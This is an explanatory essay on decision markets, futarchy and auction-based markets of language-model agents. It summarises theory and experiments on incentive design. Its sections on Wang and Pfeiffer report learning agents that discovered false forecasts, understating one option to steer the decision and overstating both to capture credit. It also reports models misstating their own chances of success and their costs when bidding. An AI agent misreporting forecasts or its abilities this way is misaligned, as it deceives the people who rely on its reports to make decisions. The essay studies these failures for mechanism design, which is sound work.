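The economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets* in 1999. The simplest kind has one prediction market for each possible action, in which traders forecast that action's result. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast, and the organiser cancels all bets on the others.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how this can reward a false report. A company has to invest in either solar or wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays for improvement under the *quadratic score*, which is

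2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities).

If the trader corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind. The trader hasn't improved the wind forecast, so it earns nothing. But if the trader also claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and the trader gets paid for its correction.

| | Honest report | False report |
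|---|---|---|
| Forecast for solar | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Forecast for wind | 2/5 | 0 |
| Company's choice | Wind | Solar |
| Trader's expected payment | 0 | 2/9 |
| Chance of profit, as the trader sees it | 40% | 33% |

Nobody tests the lie about wind, because the lie leads the company to choose solar instead. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first described this kind of manipulation in 2010. The trader wants the company to take whichever action will reveal how much the trader knew. It has not been bribed and has no interest in solar energy.

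### Giving every action a chance

A better payment rule can't solve this by itself. Chen and colleagues consider two traders who disagree only about an action the company will certainly not take. Both traders expect the same payment for any given report, so no rule can give each of them a strict reason to report its own belief. Every action must therefore have some chance of being taken.

Their repair has two parts. The decision maker chooses at random, usually with a high probability for the best-looking action and a small one for each of the rest. It then divides each payment by the probability of the action it took. If action *j* has probability *q*(*j*), a trader's expected payment is

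sum over all actions of *q*(*j*) × [score for *j* / *q*(*j*)] = sum of the scores for all actions.

The probabilities cancel, so the trader's expected payoff is the same as if the company could try every action and settle every market. The trader therefore can't gain by influencing which action the company chooses. Ought's scheme for paying Wikipedia editors relies on the same correction.

Suppose the company takes the better-looking investment 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. An honest trader now expects to earn 2/9, or about 0.22, for correcting the solar forecast. A trader that also lies about wind still expects to earn 0.22 on solar but expects to lose 0.32 on wind, for a total of about −0.10.

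The problem is the size of the payments. The honest trader earns nothing when the company invests in wind. The company invests in solar with a probability of only 1%, so the payment is made 100 times larger when it does. The trader then gains 67 if solar makes a loss and owes 67 if it makes a profit. The trader must therefore be able to cover a debt of 67 to earn an average of 0.22.

| Chance of the worse-looking action | Payments multiplied by | Trader's gain or loss if the company takes it | Average cut in the chance of profit |
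|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | 0.67 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | 67 | 0.067 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 667 | 0.0067 percentage points |

Rarer tests waste fewer decisions but require larger deposits. If traders can leave their debts unpaid, rare tests also give them a reason to gamble. The sponsor may owe large sums too. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists high-variance rewards and large worst-case losses among the costs of random choice, and looks for a way to avoid it. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes insurance that moves the sponsor's risk to a third party, which helps if the insurer can afford a rare large bill that the sponsor can't.

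According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the exact probabilities in advance, only to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. But a decision maker who draws an action it believes to be bad has a reason to draw again, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its promise to follow the draw may not be credible. Their guarantee also covers only traders who consider just the payment for their current forecast. A trader who can return later might mislead the others and then be paid for correcting them.

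A decision maker with only one adviser can avoid random choice. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert for a recommendation and paying them a percentage of the profit. An expert who gives wind a 40% chance of success and solar 33% will recommend wind if the possible profits are equal, and the company can follow the advice every time. Chen and colleagues leave open how to divide the credit among several experts, which is the problem markets were supposed to solve.

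### What learning agents did under both rules

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested decision markets on agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, a decision maker picks one of two urns and earns 1 if it is the red type and 0 if it is the blue type. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn are red, compared with one third in a blue urn. The decision maker starts with a probability for each urn. Each agent privately draws a ball from one urn, and the agents then take turns revising both probabilities. They receive payments for improving the forecast for the urn the decision maker picks.

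In one version, the decision maker picked the better-looking urn 90% of the time and the other 10%, and divided the payments by those probabilities. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to make nearly correct forecasts and did about as well as a single agent that saw all the balls. The single agent took longer to train when it had more balls to consider, but the groups' training time showed no such trend. The decision maker still earned less than it could have because it kept picking the worse-looking urn 10% of the time.

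Wang and Pfeiffer then made the decision maker always pick the urn that the forecasts rated more likely to be red. A single agent learned to report honestly in most runs, but in others it learned to understate one urn's chance of being red. Suppose the agent's red ball raises the chance that urn 1 is red from 50% to 67%, while urn 2 stands at 70%. If the agent reports honestly, the decision maker picks urn 2, whose forecast the agent hasn't improved. If it instead lowers urn 2's forecast below 67%, the decision maker picks urn 1 and the agent gets paid for improving that urn's forecast.

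The agents learned this trick only for red balls. A blue ball lowers the forecast for urn 1 to 33%, so the agent would have to push the forecast for urn 2 below 33% to change the choice. A smaller lie only makes the forecast worse. The training method improves a strategy in small steps, so it rarely finds a lie that is profitable only when it is large. A better learner might find it, so the honest runs are weak evidence that the rule is safe.

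With three agents, the first learned to overstate the chances of both urns. The later agents corrected these overstatements, and the final forecasts were accurate. The decisions were about as good as under random choice, but the first agent took a much larger share of the payments.

An agent can profit by overstating its forecasts. Suppose both urns have a 50% chance of being red, the first agent knows nothing more, and one later agent draws a ball from a random urn and reports honestly. The decision maker picks urn 1 if its ball was red, which raises its chance of being red to 67%, or if urn 2's ball was blue, which leaves urn 1's chance at 50%. These cases are equally likely, so urn 1's average chance of being red when picked is 58%, and the same holds for urn 2. The first agent's forecast counts only for the urn that ends up looking better, so it should report 58% for both. It then profits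 on average without contributing any information, so a decision market can credit the wrong agent even when it chooses well.

### The dispute over futarchy

Hanson has proposed *futarchy*, a form of government that uses decision markets. Voters decide how to measure a country's welfare, and the government adopts whichever policies traders expect to raise it. The blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prices estimate how things will turn out if the government adopts a policy. That estimate also depends on what the adoption would reveal, so it doesn't measure the policy's effect.

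Suppose Tesla's board asks traders to predict the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk. The traders have heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and would go on to damage the company to hurt him. Firing him would make the rumour more credible, so the price conditional on firing him could be low even if the firing itself would help slightly.

Letting the market decide removes the influence of the chair's motives, but Dynomight argues that prices can still be misleading. For example, suppose an organiser has two coins. One lands heads 60% of the time. The other always lands on the same side, and a trader thinks there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. The organiser will flip the coin whose contract has the higher final price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

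The trader may pay more for the trick coin even though it is less likely to land heads. If others discover that it always lands tails, its price will drop and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win. When the truth is certain to come out, a contract bought for 80 cents earns an average profit of 0.59 × 20 = 11.8 cents.

The refund is another free option because it lets the buyer keep the good results and hand back the bad ones, so the price is too high. Under forced sale, the price is too low because the owner of a reward contract keeps the bad results and gives up the good ones.

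A user of the prediction-market site Manifold created a market based on this example. Traders soon pushed the trick coin's price up to 90%. Another user set up extra markets to correct the price, but they didn't close the gap. The test confirms that traders respond to the incentive, but not that ordinary policies create it, since the odds were known and the market was built around the refund. One defender compared the problem to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elections that designers have to guard against but not a reason to abolish them.

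Manifold's users also tried futarchy at rock-paper-scissors, letting conditional markets choose their moves against a single player who had to lock in his own move before each market opened. They won four rounds to three. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the markets chose well.

Several replies to Dynomight argue that bidding up the trick coin is safe only while someone else will make the final judgment. A trader whose bid pushes the coin into first place, and so changes the decision, can't treat the high price as a sign that others have investigated, and should bid only what the coin seems to be worth. They add that investigating becomes more profitable when too few people do it. Dynomight accepts that a trader who is sure to bid last has a reason to be honest, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second.

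Hanson replied that prices will converge to whichever conditional estimate wins bets, and that this is the estimate a decision maker should use. He had pointed out in 2013 that prices can be badly distorted when decision makers know things that traders don't. His remedies are to let the decision makers trade or to let the market make the decision. These remedies deal with the Tesla example, but they don't remove the refund in the coin example.

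Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can make honest bids best for everyone if it cancels all bets whenever the price is too low. The reasoning is close to that of Chen and colleagues. Two traders may have beliefs that differ only in what would happen in the cancelled cases, and no payment will ever reflect that difference. The proof does not apply when the choice is random, because bets are then never certain to be cancelled.

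### Does random choice defeat the purpose?

Another critic argues that randomising can't save futarchy. In the critic's main example, a government considers building a giant bronze bull that will cost more than it is worth. Traders believe the market tends to approve such projects when the economy is strong, so they take approval as a sign of a strong economy.

Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare will be 15 in good times and 5 in bad times, and the bull lowers it by 1. If the market approves the bull in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, expected welfare after approval is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 12. Expected welfare after rejection is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Approval looks better by 5, even though the bull lowers welfare by 1.

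The critic assumes the 80% rather than deriving it from how traders would behave. If traders knew times were good, they would compare 14 with the bull to 15 without it, and reject the bull. The critic agrees that the distortion shrinks as traders become better informed, but this also means the distortion is worst when a market has the most to add.

Hanson and others have suggested deciding perhaps 1% or 5% of cases at random. If the government flips a coin in 5% of cases, the approval rates move only from 80% and 20% to 78.5% and 21.5%. The bull's apparent advantage falls from 5 to 4.7. Under ordinary payments, the government would have to decide more than 83% of cases at random before the market rejected the bull.

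This calculation leaves out the other part of Chen and colleagues' fix, in which the organiser also divides each payment by the probability of the decision. Good times then no longer count for more in one market than in the other, so traders expect 9 with the bull and 10 without it, even if random choices are rare. The critic is therefore wrong to claim that no payment rule can both reveal a policy's effect and let the government act on it, at least for traders who care only about their current payment.

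Traders with other interests are harder to deal with. The critic also considers a market that settles bets only in a random 1% of cases, split evenly between two contractors. In 80% of the remaining cases, officials choose the contractor with the higher price. A bad contractor that props up its own price wins the job 79% of the time but has to settle its bets only 0.5% of the time, so it could risk losing 158 times the job's value and still expect a profit. Dividing payments by 0.5% makes a false forecast 200 times as expensive. The loss the contractor can afford, before that multiplication, falls to 0.79 times the job's value, but somebody then has to make sure that it can pay the multiplied amount.

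Honest traders also have to lock up money for bets that rarely settle. Someone who sees a chance to make 10% on a $1 bet must set aside the whole dollar, but the bet will settle only one time in 200, so the average return is 0.05%. A commenter suggests letting traders post as collateral a claim that pays $1 only if the random draw settles the market. Such a claim should cost about half a cent, so the average return on the money spent is 10% again. The seller must be able to pay if the draw settles the market, but a seller with claims on many separate draws would rarely have to pay for more than a few at once.

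## What have experiments with markets of language-model agents found?

Chang and colleagues' learning agents had to discover what a state was worth by winning and losing auctions. A designer can ask an agent built on a language model how likely it is to succeed and what the work will cost, but experiments from 2026 suggest that the answers aren't accurate enough to give a market sensible prices from its first auction. The markets that researchers have built get their prices in other ways.

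### Can a language model price its own work?

*Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a 2026 blog post by Rohit Krishnan and Andrey Fradkin, describes a test of six models on 93 programming tasks. Each task is a real problem from a software project, with automatic tests that show whether a fix works. Before starting a task, the model estimates its chance of solving it in one attempt and the number of tokens it will use. Tokens are word fragments, and the number used determines the bill. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gives the full results.

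| Model | Stated chance | Actual pass rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

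The models succeeded about equally often, but their stated chances of success differed by more than 30 percentage points. Only the two Claude models forecast better than a baseline that gave the average pass rate for every task. All six models used more tokens than they had forecast. According to the blog post, the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens was 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini. The paper's main text gives 0.02 as the overall figure, but its appendix gives 0.19, which agrees with the post.

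Fradkin and Krishnan then turned the forecasts into bids. In their auction, the buyer pays the agent for a success, so a lower bid is more likely to win, and an agent that fails loses $2. An agent with a chance *p* of success breaks even at

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

If we ignore the small token cost, Gemini's average stated chance of passing gives a bid of about $0.15, while its actual pass rate would give $0.48. GPT-5.2 had the same pass rate, but its stated chance gives a bid of $1.16. Each model bid against a random price limit between $0 and $1 instead of against rivals. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

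Gemini also made the largest reported profit, about $0.30 per task. This is hard to explain, because it could hardly have earned more than $0.40 per task before penalties, and penalties should have cost it about $0.33. Either Gemini rarely won the tasks it couldn't solve, or the reported profit leaves out some of the penalties.

Giving each model a summary of its own record helped a little. The summary listed its pass rate on the other tasks, how over- or underconfident it had been, and how badly it had underestimated token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but average profit in the auction fell slightly, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. If a model gives every task an 80% chance and solves 80% of them, its estimates are right on average, but the buyer can't tell from its bids which tasks it will fail, and needs to know that to send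 each task to the right agent.

Fradkin and Krishnan also let the six models bid for 50 of the tasks in a working system, where a second model could try a task after the first had failed. The market solved 29 tasks, and GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24. When they ran the market again under nominally the same conditions, it solved 23. A version in which one language model assigned all the work solved 27, and a market whose bidders had seen their own records solved 28. The two runs of the original market differed by six tasks, so we can't tell from these results which method is best. Stronger models have also come out since.

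### Prices set by survival

In *Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026, no agent ever revises its bid. All the agents share one language model, whose internal settings stay fixed, so they differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. Each agent has

- a *wake-up condition*, which is a prompt that the model uses to decide whether the agent should compete for the current state;
- a second prompt that describes how to act;
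- a frozen bid, which it receives when it first wakes up;
- a wealth, which rises and falls with its earnings.

At each step, the awake agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, as in the bucket brigade. The first agent in a task pays the house, and the last one collects the reward for the outcome.

A newcomer bids slightly more than the highest rival at the first state where it wakes up, so it wins that auction and is tested at least once. Suppose the highest rival bids 6 and the newcomer bids 6.1. If the newcomer's action brings in 7 on average, including the next agent's payment, it gains 0.9 per turn and takes over from its rival. The next newcomer bids 6.2, and so on. An agent that enters at 7.1 loses money and eventually goes bankrupt. Prices can therefore climb towards 7 even though no agent changes its bid.

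A theorem in the paper's appendix shows that if the same situation keeps recurring, its payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving, the highest surviving bid ends up within one entry premium of what the best agent can earn. The team also tried bids proposed by the language model, a single bid for everyone, and Holland's scheme of bidding in proportion to wealth. The frozen bids worked best, but the paper gives no figures for the others.

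Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes those whose wealth falls below zero. It creates new agents by varying the prompts of rich ones ("exploitation") and rewriting the prompts of failed ones ("exploration"). In a programming task, for example, one agent was prompted to request a costly evaluation whenever the code had changed. After several evaluations showed no improvement, the system rewrote the prompt so that the agent would first check that the program ran and was likely to score better.

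### What the five tasks show

The agents in these experiments are deliberately limited. Some can use only one tool, some can write only short answers, and others have a narrow role such as planning or checking. Most comparisons are with agents that can do the whole task.

| Task | Market | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Mean 43.9%, best run 57.0% | One complete agent: 51.9% |
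| Financial research | Mean 52.5%, best run 65.0% | One complete agent: 45%; agents that debate: 50%; complete agents that share experience: 50% |
| Scientific research | Mean 8.5%, best run 20.0% | Complete agents that share experience: mean 1.8%, best run 5.0% |
| Fitting computations to a chip (lower is better) | 39.3 | One complete agent: 43.1; a specialised search method: 80.2 |
| Cutting the cost of data transfers (lower is better) | Mean 673, best run 657 | One program that evolves code: 930; repeated attempts by several agents without selection: 999 |

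The headline result for mathematics is a rise from 15.9% to 57.0%, but the higher figure is from the best run. The mean was 43.9%, which is 8 points below the complete agent's score, though that score comes from the model's official results, not a run under the same conditions. The market clearly improved its limited agents, but on average it didn't make them better than one agent with no limits. With a second model, the market reached 45.1%, compared with an official score of 44.3%, and the paper gives no separate mean for that experiment.

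The test sets for finance and science have only 20 questions each, so one question is worth 5 percentage points. In the main comparison for finance, the market scored 60%, two questions more than the best alternative. The result for data transfers is stronger. The market's average cost over three attempts was 28% lower than the rival program's, and the market used 30 rounds of improvement, compared with the rival's 300.

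To find out which rules matter, the team removed them one at a time in the financial task:

| Version | Mean | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copying successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without rewriting failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from replacing agents. The auction adds 4.5 points to the mean, less than one question out of 20. The payments may still matter, because they help determine which agents grow rich enough to be copied. But none of the reported variations removes only the payments to earlier agents, so we can't tell how much the market's way of assigning credit contributes. In mathematics, multiplying the rent by 10, or the rewards by 0.2 or 4, lowered the mean to between 39.0% and 41.8%.

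Another experiment tested whether a more capable agent would take over. The team added a generalist with all four financial tools to the group of specialists, who had one each. The generalist's family grew briefly around the eleventh task, then shrank back to a single agent, while two of the specialist families grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's prompt had filled up with cautions about every part of the job, whereas the specialists' prompts had become more exact about their own part. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable agent would take over, but the team didn't test whether an agent that starts out rich would.

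### Bids learned from profits and losses

Gemp and colleagues leave the work to language models but give each agent a small neural network to set its bids. They keep the repeated auctions of Chang and colleagues and drop the copied bidders. Competing agents may now differ in their costs, prompts and documents, and each must pay for its own computation. An agent's network estimates the state's value to it, which is the expected price of the next state minus the cost of the work. It then bids a fraction of that value:

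bid = fraction × (expected price of the next state − cost).

Under the best of the learning rules tested, an agent bids a fraction of the value it assigns to a state, lowering that fraction after each win and raising it after each loss. For example, an agent that values a state at 80 and bids 90% of that offers 72, and gains 8 if it wins.

How far an agent can lower its bid depends on how much its closest rival values the state. Suppose the better agent values the state at 80. If the rival values it at 70, the better agent has to bid about 70 and keeps 10. If the rival values it at only 20, the better agent can bid just over 20, and the previous agent gets about a quarter of the value it created. Differences between agents therefore make it profitable to take part, but that profit reduces the credit for earlier work.

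Gemp and colleagues show the extreme case with a simulated chain of translators, in which each translator works between two languages and a finished translation earns $1. Translating directly from French to English costs $0.50, while going through Spanish costs $0.02. With only one translator for each pair of languages, the sole buyer of an unfinished translation offers almost nothing. The previous translator can't cover its costs and goes bankrupt, which leaves another unfinished translation with a single buyer, and the bankruptcies spread back to the start of the chain. The plain Vickrey rule avoids this only with a subsidy, which reached $0.88 at one step.

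Adding a second translator for each language pair, with slightly different costs, restored a $0.04 route from French to Korean under only two of the four learning rules. Under one of the other two, an agent that had correctly learned its rival's bid still bid too low half the time. With four translators per pair, all four rules restored the route.

Low bids can also send work to the wrong agent. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study how much value this can destroy when agents bid for a single request. An agent worth 80 might bid 55 in the hope of a bargain and lose to an agent worth 60 that bids 56. In equilibrium, a first-price auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. If at least two bidders always value the request at a share α of the average best value or more, the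 guarantee rises to

(1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*.

For α = 0.5, that is about 82%. The guarantee is weaker if close competitors are sometimes missing. If two agents reach 90% of the average best value in at least 90% of cases, the guarantee is still 63%. With four such agents it is 74%, and with 16 it is 84%.

These figures measure whether the right agent gets the work, not how much the seller receives. A lone buyer who gets a state worth 80 for almost nothing causes no loss by this measure, although the seller gets almost no credit. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the platform could enter its own model as a bidder. In a chain of sales, that model's bid would also set a minimum price for the seller.

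Gemp and colleagues tested their market on three tasks with real language models. In News Market, pairs of agents search four collections of invented documents, and another agent writes the answer. In HotpotQA, agents must find the two useful paragraphs among ten. The table gives the success rate and the cost per question in US cents.

| Task | Market | One agent, same model | One agent, larger model |
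|---|---|---|---|
| News Market | 73.4% (0.102¢) | 48.4% (0.035¢) | 78.8% (1.060¢) |
| HotpotQA | 85.0% (0.344¢) | 84.8% (0.042¢) | 91.2% (1.677¢) |

In News Market, the cheap agents performed nearly as well as the larger model for about a tenth of the cost. In HotpotQA, the market cost about eight times as much as one agent using the same model and did no better. Most of that cost came from an "assessor", a central language model that scores from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be at each step. The agents set their bids from these scores. In News Market, the assessor has instructions to give the answering agent a low score until the others have found the necessary facts. The results therefore don't show how well the agents would do without a central assessor.

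The results also depend heavily on how the agents learn to bid. When a standard reinforcement learning method replaced the best rule, success rates fell to 40% in News Market and 58% in HotpotQA, well below the single agent's.

The third task, Omni-MATH, consists of olympiad problems. Some agents write solutions, others check or repair them, and one bids for the right to submit the current answer, so the auction also determines when to stop. The market solved 74.8% of the problems with an average of 0.28 repairs each, while a language model that decided when to make repairs solved 72.6% with an average of 0.24. Much of the benefit comes from choosing which solutions to repair, since making two repairs to every solution solved only 71.8%.

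### Selling parts of the state

In all of these chains, whoever wins an auction buys the whole state. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this a *deep market*, because a single good passes through a long series of agents. In 2025 they proposed a *wide market*, which divides the state into several goods. An agent can change only the goods it owns. In the village example, the site, the rig and the pump could be separate goods. The fitter could then work on the pump while the driller drills, and neither would have to judge what everything else was worth.

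Agents can work out what to pay for their inputs from the prices of their outputs. If a workshop turns each extra unit of ore into half a unit of steel, and steel sells for 10, another unit of ore is worth 5 to it. With several products, the workshop adds up these amounts:

value of one more unit of an input = sum over products of (extra product × its price).

Repeating this calculation from the final products back to the raw materials gives every good a price. *Backpropagation*, the usual method for training neural networks, uses the same kind of calculation to find how each part of the network affects the result.

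Ownership also works differently. At every step, each agent in effect sells all its goods at the current prices and buys the bundle it wants, so an agent that keeps its goods pays itself. A reward contract would therefore sell for its current price, whatever the owner had paid. If two wealthy buyers had both seen the coin land heads, the owner would receive 15.

But the proposed rules don't let an agent bid more than its cash, even for something it already owns. Suppose an agent has 12 and pays 10 for the contract. After heads, it knows the contract is worth 15 but can bid only the 2 it has left, so a lone rival could take it for little more than 2. That is worse for the owner than a forced sale at the original price. The same thing can happen in the deep version. Owners could protect themselves if the market let them bid more than their cash for their own goods, since they would be paying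 themselves anyway.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave two larger problems open. The first is how to find the prices. This is often computationally intractable, and the usual results assume that buyers can substitute one good for another, which a driller who needs both the site and the rig can't do. The second is how to define property when agents observe only part of the state. For example, two drillers might own separate sites above the same underground water, and each could lower the value of the other's property without touching it.

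For language models, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest selling the right to read part of a shared text. A buyer can't tell what a passage is worth without reading it, but has no reason to pay once it has read it. One remedy is for a second language model to read the passage, place the bid and then lose its memory of the passage. They report no experiments with either kind of market.

### What happens when luck changes the value?

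None of these studies tests a late bidder, an agent that waits for good news before it bids. Fradkin and Krishnan auction each task before the work begins, and no news arrives before the sale is final. Trivedi and colleagues analyse single sales. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work. The appendices of *Economy of Minds* contain proofs about agents that bid too much and groups that collude, but no theorem or experiment about late bidders.

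The original Hyena example can't arise in the two working markets, because the buyer pays its own bid. In the language-model tasks of Gemp and colleagues, the bidders also get their scores from the same assessor, so no agent learns the news before the others. But in *Economy of Minds*, an agent whose bid never changes can still use its wake-up condition to select lucky states. The paper doesn't examine this, but we can work through an example.

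Suppose agent A's action leads to a coin flip, and the next state is worth 15 after heads and 5 after tails. Agent B wakes up in both cases and bids 9, so it earns 1 per turn on average. Then a new agent joins, which wakes up only after heads and bids 9.1, gaining 5.9 each time. B now wins only after tails, when it pays 9 for a state worth 5. If B has a wealth of 10, it goes bankrupt after three such losses.

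A has lost nothing so far. But if B's replacement wakes up only after tails, it has no rivals there and enters with a bid of 0.1. A's average income then falls from about 9 to 4.6. If A bids 8 for its own turn, it loses 3.4 per turn on average and eventually goes bankrupt too, although its action creates a state worth 10 on average. Meanwhile, an agent whose action leads to a safe state worth 7 can survive if later agents compete for that state.

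More newcomers would eventually correct the prices, but if each raises the bid by 0.1, it takes 59 of them to reach 15 after heads and 49 to reach 5 after tails. A larger premium would correct the prices faster but leave them less exact.

The bankruptcy rule lets chance distort credit in a second way. Agents can bid more than they own, and the system removes them only after their wealth has turned negative. During training, it then restores the survivors' wealth and repeats the task without the bankrupt agent. The agent in the earlier example owns 2 and bids 8 for an even chance of 12 or nothing. If the gamble succeeds, the seller keeps the 8. If it fails, the system removes the agent, and the seller has to sell again in the repeated task. When debts simply vanished, the seller bore part of the loss. Here, restoring the seller's wealth cancels the failed sale, so the seller can collect 8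 from such a buyer for a state worth only 6 on average.

The gambler loses 2 per turn on average, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning its first two gambles, which leaves it with 10. If that makes it the richest agent, the system may create new agents from its prompt. *Economy of Minds* proves that an agent that keeps overbidding will eventually go bankrupt. But the financial agents trained on only 30 tasks and the mathematical agents on 100. The system then froze the population for testing, including any overbidders that had been lucky enough to avoid bankruptcy.
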